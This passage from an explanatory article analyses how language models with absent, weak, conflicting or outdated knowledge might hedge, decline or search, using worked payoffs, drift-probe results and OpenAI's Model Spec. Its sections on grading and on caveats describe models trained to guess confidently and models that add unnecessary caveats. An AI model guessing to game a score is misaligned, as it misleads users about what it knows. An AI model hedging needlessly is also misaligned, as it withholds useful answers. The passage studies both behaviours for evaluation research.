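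The models' claims also depended on the wording of the prompt. When GPT-5 was told to answer as if it were the month before each event, it claimed prior knowledge of 1% of the facts instead of 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from mid-2021, but it still claimed to know facts from the next seven quarters. GPT-5 did much better, saying it did not know almost all of the 231 facts from after its knowledge ran out. But every question named a month or a date, which a model can compare with its knowledge cutoff. A question like "Who coaches the team now?" gives no date, and the model may treat the last year of its training text as the present.

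## How should each state change what a model does?

A model's state can guide its behaviour even if the model can't describe that state. Software around the model can sample several answers, read hidden states or check how often a post gets a new holder, and then decide whether to show an answer, qualify it or search first. The software should make a different decision for each of the four models asked about the coach.

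| What the model read | State | Most useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the team | Absent knowledge | Search, or admit to not knowing |
| One passing mention of B | Weak knowledge | Check the name, or offer it as a guess |
| Many pages naming A, many naming B | Stored conflict | Name both, with dates or sources |
| Many pages naming A, none naming B | Outdated answer | Search, or name A and give the date of the information |

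Ren and colleagues wanted models to give a reason for declining to answer because the reason determines the next step. The model should ask the user what they meant if a question is ambiguous, and use a tool such as a search engine if the question is beyond its ability.

### Two models with the same confidence

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, any answer that leaves out the truth is worth -2, and declining is worth 0. Naming two coaches is worth 0.7 if one of them is right, because the user still has to find out which. Suppose also that the models' probabilities are calibrated, so that answers with a probability of 45% are right 45% of the time.

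One model assigns 45% probability each to A and B, and 10% to everyone else combined. Naming A alone scores 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 2 = −0.65 on average. Naming both scores 0.90 × 0.7 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.43, so the model should name both.

Another model gives A 45% and eleven other coaches 5% each. Naming A alone is again worth −0.65. Naming a second coach as well raises the chance of including the right one only to 50%, so that answer is also worth −0.65 (0.50 × 0.7 − 0.50 × 2). This model should decline, although its top answer is as probable as the other model's.

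More generally, if the two most probable answers have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the values are:

- One answer: 3*p*₁ − 2
- Two answers: 2.7(*p*₁ + *p*₂) − 2

With these payoffs, giving one answer is better than declining if that answer's probability is above 67%. Giving two answers is better than declining if their combined probability is above 74%, and better than giving one if the less likely answer is more than a ninth as probable as the more likely one.

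Suppose the model can also search. A search finds the right answer 90% of the time and otherwise leads the model to a wrong one, and we deduct 0.3 points for the time and money it takes. The expected score from searching is therefore 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model split between A and B still does slightly better by naming both, but the model with twelve candidates should search.

The table shows how much a system would gain by distinguishing the two cases, assuming they are equally common. It compares the best single policy for both with the best choice for each.

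| Search | Same policy for both | Best choice for each |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | 0 | 0.22 |
| Costs 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Costs 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In this example, the distinction is worth a lot when searching is expensive or impossible and almost nothing when it is cheap.

Calibration is also a strong assumption for stored conflicts. Training pushes a model towards the proportions in its text, so a 45:45 split may show only that as many pages name A as name B, not that the two are equally likely to be the coach today. If the model can recall that the pages naming B are newer, B should get most of the probability, and once B passes 90%, naming B alone is the better reply.

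Asking about particular years may help a model recall the order in which conflicting answers were true. In the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues found in small base models, prompts that gave a year produced the newer name far more often than prompts that asked for the current fact.

### How long a confident answer stays usable

The model whose training text named only A as coach gives A a probability of 95%, so naming A would be worth 0.85 at the knowledge cutoff. If the probability that the coach has changed since then is *h*, the chance that A is still right is 0.95 × (1 − *h*).

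For a club that replaces its coach every two years, the change-rate formula gave a 63% chance of a new coach two years after the cutoff. A then has a 35% chance of being right, so naming A is worth −0.95. For a central bank that replaces its governor every twelve years, the formula gave a 15% chance of a new governor, and naming the last known one is still worth 0.41. The table shows how long each answer remains the best choice.

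| Post | Until declining is better | Until searching is better |
|---|---|---|
| Coach, replaced every 2 years | About 8 months | About 4 months |
| Governor, replaced every 12 years | About 4 years | About 2 years |

The spread of the model's answers would not reveal either deadline, and naming a second coach would not help much, because the model has never read about B.

Including a date in the answer is safer. "A was the coach in September 2022" is as likely to be true now as it was then, and the user can see what to check. But it is of limited use to someone who needs to know who coaches the team today.

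### What a drift signal adds

Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can check only some of its answers. For each of their six chat models (2 to 9 billion parameters), they ranked the test questions by a score and replaced the model's answers to the top 20% with the correct ones from Wikidata. They compared their drift probe with several other ways of choosing which answers to check.

| Method of choosing | Outdated facts caught |
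|---|---|
| Random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe trained to detect right answers | 29% |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The probe for right answers used the same kind of classifier and the same position in the text as the drift probe. Its poor result shows that a probe's success depends on its training labels as well as its access to hidden states.

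The change-rate rule again did well. A developer who can't see a commercial model's hidden states could still apply it to any post with a recorded history. The rule can't rank the 8% of questions about posts with no recorded change before the cutoff. On those questions, the drift probe did only slightly better than entropy, catching 48% of the outdated facts compared with 44%.

Elbadry and colleagues also report that when entropy was used to choose which questions to check, 29% had to be checked to match the accuracy reached by checking 20% chosen with the drift probe. These accuracy figures are puzzling because checking 20% at random gave an accuracy of 71.7%, which implies that the models' own answers were right about 65% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the same models got only 8–24% of unchanged questions right. The simulation must have used easier questions or a more lenient standard,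 so the shares of outdated facts caught are probably the better guide.

A second experiment counted only errors in which the model named someone who had held the post. With 20% of questions checked, the drift probe caught an average of 66% of these errors in four of the models, while the best of nine existing methods caught 34%. The gap was widest in Qwen-2.5-7B (84% against 38%) and narrowest in Llama-3.1-8B (54% against 46%). One method based on a direction for confidence caught only 4% in Gemma-2-9B, far fewer than random checks would. It rarely selected outdated answers for checking, presumably because the model gave them confidently.

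None of the nine methods had been trained on examples of drift, which gave the probe an advantage. The experiment also left out the change-rate rule, the probe's strongest competitor in the simulation.

Training such a probe does not require an exact cutoff date, which developers often don't publish. When Elbadry and colleagues assumed they knew the cutoff only to within a year either way, and dropped training facts whose label was then unclear, the average AUROC over 18 kinds of fact fell from 0.882 to 0.840. To decide whether a search is worth 0.3 points, however, a system would need the actual chance that the answer is out of date, not just a good ranking.

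### OpenAI's rules for expressing uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully comply. It ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

When to hedge depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, not just on their ranking. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 0.7 and a hedged wrong one is worth −0.5, with the other values as before. If the model can't search, it should then hedge when its leading answer has a probability between 42% and 83%, decline below that range, and answer plainly above it.

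For the model that gives A 45% and eleven other answers 5% each, offering A as a guess scores 0.04 on average, barely better than declining. The model that read one passing mention of B and gives it 12% should still decline, because its guess would score −0.36 on average. If mistakes are much more serious, with a wrong answer scoring −10 when confident and −5 when hedged, the range in which the model should hedge narrows to between 88% and 94%. OpenAI likewise asks for more caution when an error could cause serious harm, and suggests mentioning uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does.

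OpenAI suggests different wording for different states. A model with no leading guess can use "I don't know", and one with a leading guess that may well be wrong can use "I think". OpenAI lists outdated information as a separate cause of uncertainty and suggests "If my information is up to date" for it. None of the suggested phrases fits a model with two equally strong answers. The closest guidance is on ambiguous questions. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model may respond with a question about which of several teams they mean. If a user asks about colleges in "Rochester", it should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that there are others.

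Two of OpenAI's examples concern hashes, strings of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model should give it plainly, and adding "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is not widely published, so the model should recommend a tool that computes it. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even with "I believe" in front. This agrees with the arithmetic, because the chance of guessing a hash is practically zero and a tool gives the right answer with almost no effort.

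OpenAI prefers that models search rather than hedge when asked about facts that change. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web, then give an estimate with its date and source. Presenting the 2022 census figure as current is a violation.

A model can also break the rules by declining to answer. Responding to a difficult mathematics problem with "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, while reporting several failed attempts and offering to continue is only a minor fault.

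According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to these rules clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

### Why grading can reward guessing

Rules about uncertainty often conflict with the way developers grade their models. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A model that knows nothing about a team and has a 2% chance of guessing its coach scores 0.02 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining.

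Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right.

| Grading | Declines when it doesn't know | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 60 | 64 |
| Right minus wrong | 60 | 28 |
| Right minus twice the wrong | 60 | −8 |

A developer who selects models by the first score will prefer the one that made 36 errors. If the same score is the reward in reinforcement learning, training will directly push the model towards guessing. Ren and colleagues saw something like this in Qwen3-4B, which became worse at indicating its limits after training only on answerable mathematics problems.

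If each wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). Artificial Analysis's knowledge index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets the threshold at 50%. The penalty of 2 in the coaching example sets it at 67%. Test designers can thus choose how cautious a model should be, and could state the penalty in the question so that the model can adapt to it.

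A penalty encourages a model to decline at the right time, but it gives no credit for naming both sides of a conflict. A strict grader would mark "A or B" as wrong, which would teach a model with a stored conflict to pick one or decline. If a grader accepted any reply containing the right name, a model could score full marks by listing every coach it has read about. Partial credit that shrinks as the list grows, like the 0.7 for two names, would avoid both problems.

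### Training on labelled knowledge states

Rewards based only on whether an answer is right or wrong may encourage a model to guess. *FAITH* describes an attempt to improve on them by telling a model its own state during training. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 on three sets of factual questions. They asked each question six times, with a different worked example in the prompt each time, then gave the question one of four labels.

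| Right answers out of six | Meanings of the six answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | All the same | Has knowledge, honest |
| At least one | Different | Has knowledge, not honest |
| None | All the same | Lacks knowledge, honest |
| None | Different | Lacks knowledge, not honest |

"Honest" here means only that the answers agree. A model that named the outdated coach six times would count as honest and lacking knowledge. A model that split its answers between A and B would count as dishonest, and so would one with a weak preference for the right answer, so the scheme can't teach a model to respond differently to weak knowledge and stored conflict.

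The researchers then trained each model in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned it to give the right answer when the prompt contained the question and its label.
2. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer plus a bonus or penalty of 1 or 2 points that depended on the label.
3. They trained a separate model to revise the answer after reading three passages from Wikipedia.

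Another model learned to predict the label from the question alone, which avoids asking each new question six times. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. Precision is the share of right answers among questions the model is judged to know. Truthfulness is the share of all questions where the model answered a known question correctly or declined an unknown one. The training data did not include WebQuestions.

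| Training | TriviaQA: precision | TriviaQA: truthfulness | WebQuestions: precision | WebQuestions: truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.8 | 52.6 | 66.5 | 31.2 |
| InFact, an earlier method | 80.1 | 57.8 | 66.9 | 33.4 |
| Fine-tuning with labels | 81.2 | 58.8 | 66.9 | 33.1 |
| Labels and reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 59.8 | 67.3 | 33.8 |
| All three steps | 84.2 | 60.7 | 68.0 | 34.0 |

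The labels seem to help the model give answers it already has. Llama's average precision was about 2 points higher with labels in words than with the numerical scores of an earlier method, when both methods used fine-tuning alone. But the gains over the best earlier methods are small, especially on questions unlike those in training.

The reward is also similar to a right-or-wrong reward. The bonus depends on the question's label, which the researchers fixed before the model answered, so every reply to a given question gets the same bonus. A right answer always earns 1 point more than a wrong answer or "I don't know". The bonus therefore gives the model no reason to decline, and neither does the fine-tuning step, because it supplies the right answer even when the label is "lacks knowledge".

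The results fit this reading. If refusals added nothing to truthfulness, it would equal precision multiplied by the share of questions the model is judged to know. On TriviaQA, truthfulness was about 72% of precision after each of the three steps, so nearly all the improvement probably came from right answers.

The number of samples also matters more than the researchers suggest. They conclude that six are enough, but increasing the number to twelve raised truthfulness on TriviaQA from 59.8% to 64.7% before the retrieval step. Part of this gain may come from the scoring. A right answer adds to truthfulness only if the question counts as known, and more questions count as known with more samples because the model is more likely to get each one right at least once.

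### Too many caveats, or too few readers

Hedging makes an answer less useful when the model is very likely to be right. At a 95% probability of being correct, a plain answer is worth 0.85 and a hedged one 0.64 under the values used above. If every reply carries the same warning, users also can't use it to decide which replies to check. OpenAI seems to have seen excessive hedging as a practical problem, since its release notes for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing".

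A system that distinguished the states could use fewer and more specific caveats. For example, it could warn about its knowledge cutoff when asked who coaches a football team, but not when asked for someone's date of birth.

Conversely, people may ignore caveats. If a user reads "I think it's A" as "It's A", a wrong guess does as much harm as a confident error. In the example where A has 45%, offering the guess was worth 0.04 if everyone noticed the hedge, but declining would be better if even 6% of users ignored it. As the share of users who ignore the hedge rises towards 100%, the probability a model needs before offering a guess rises from 42% to 67%, the same as for a plain answer.

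This is a reason to prefer specific replies to general warnings. "A was the coach in 2022, but I can't confirm that this is still true" puts the limit inside the answer, where it is perhaps harder to miss than a warning at the end. Naming both coaches has a similar advantage, because the user has to notice that there are two.

Naming both can also mislead. If B replaced A as coach last year, saying "Some sources name A and others name B" makes a settled fact look disputed. The model should say that B is the coach and A was the coach before, or just name B if the user isn't interested in the history. Presenting a widely repeated mistake as a rival answer misleads in the same way. A model should present two answers as rivals only if it can't tell which is current or better supported, or if the sources really are in dispute.

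A detector that only registers two strong answers can't separate these cases. It would also need the date and source of each claim. There is only weak evidence that models can recall when they learned a fact, so searching for the dates is usually more reliable than asking the model to reconstruct them.

### Why not always search?

If a search is cheap and accurate, much of this analysis becomes unnecessary. Under the payoffs used here, searching beats answering from memory if

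*r* − *p* > *c*/3

where *r* is the chance that the search leads to the right answer, *p* is the chance that the model's own answer is right, and *c* is the cost of the search. At a cost of 0.3, the search must be at least 10 percentage points more reliable than the model's memory.

Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions it receives with 95% reliability and has no idea about the rest. Searching every time is worth 0.40 per question, while searching only when the model doesn't know is worth 0.76. Even with no penalty for searching, using a 90% reliable search every time would be worth only 0.70, because it would replace some right answers with wrong ones. If the penalty were 0.05 and the search were 99% reliable, searching every time would be worth 0.92 and there would be no reason to be selective.

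Undetected drift strengthens the case for searching. If half of the answers the model seems to know concern coaches in the position described earlier and have only a 35% chance of still being right, relying on memory is worth −0.04 per question, while searching every time is still worth 0.40. A reasonable compromise is to search whenever a question concerns something likely to have changed since the cutoff. Pletenev and colleagues found that a small classifier can identify questions with changeable answers from their wording alone, so this policy doesn't require access to hidden states.

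The simulations by Elbadry and colleagues assume that every check supplies the right answer, but real searches are less dependable. In the tests of *FAITH*, 87% of the revising model's changes on TriviaQA corrected a wrong answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, harmful changes were at least as common as helpful ones. Some failures occurred when misleading information in a retrieved passage contradicted an answer the model had already got right.

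Search results can also reproduce the conflict they were meant to settle. A search for the team's coach may return old pages that name A and new pages that name B, so the contradiction in the model's weights reappears in its prompt. Models often handle contradictory passages badly, as did the agents that Sun and colleagues tested.

Dates can resolve such a conflict if one page is simply older, and an announcement from the club should count for more than a copied profile. If reliable sources still disagree, further searching may only add more pages on each side. The model is then in much the same position as one that has learned two well-documented versions and can't search, and the best reply is again to give both versions and say where each comes from.
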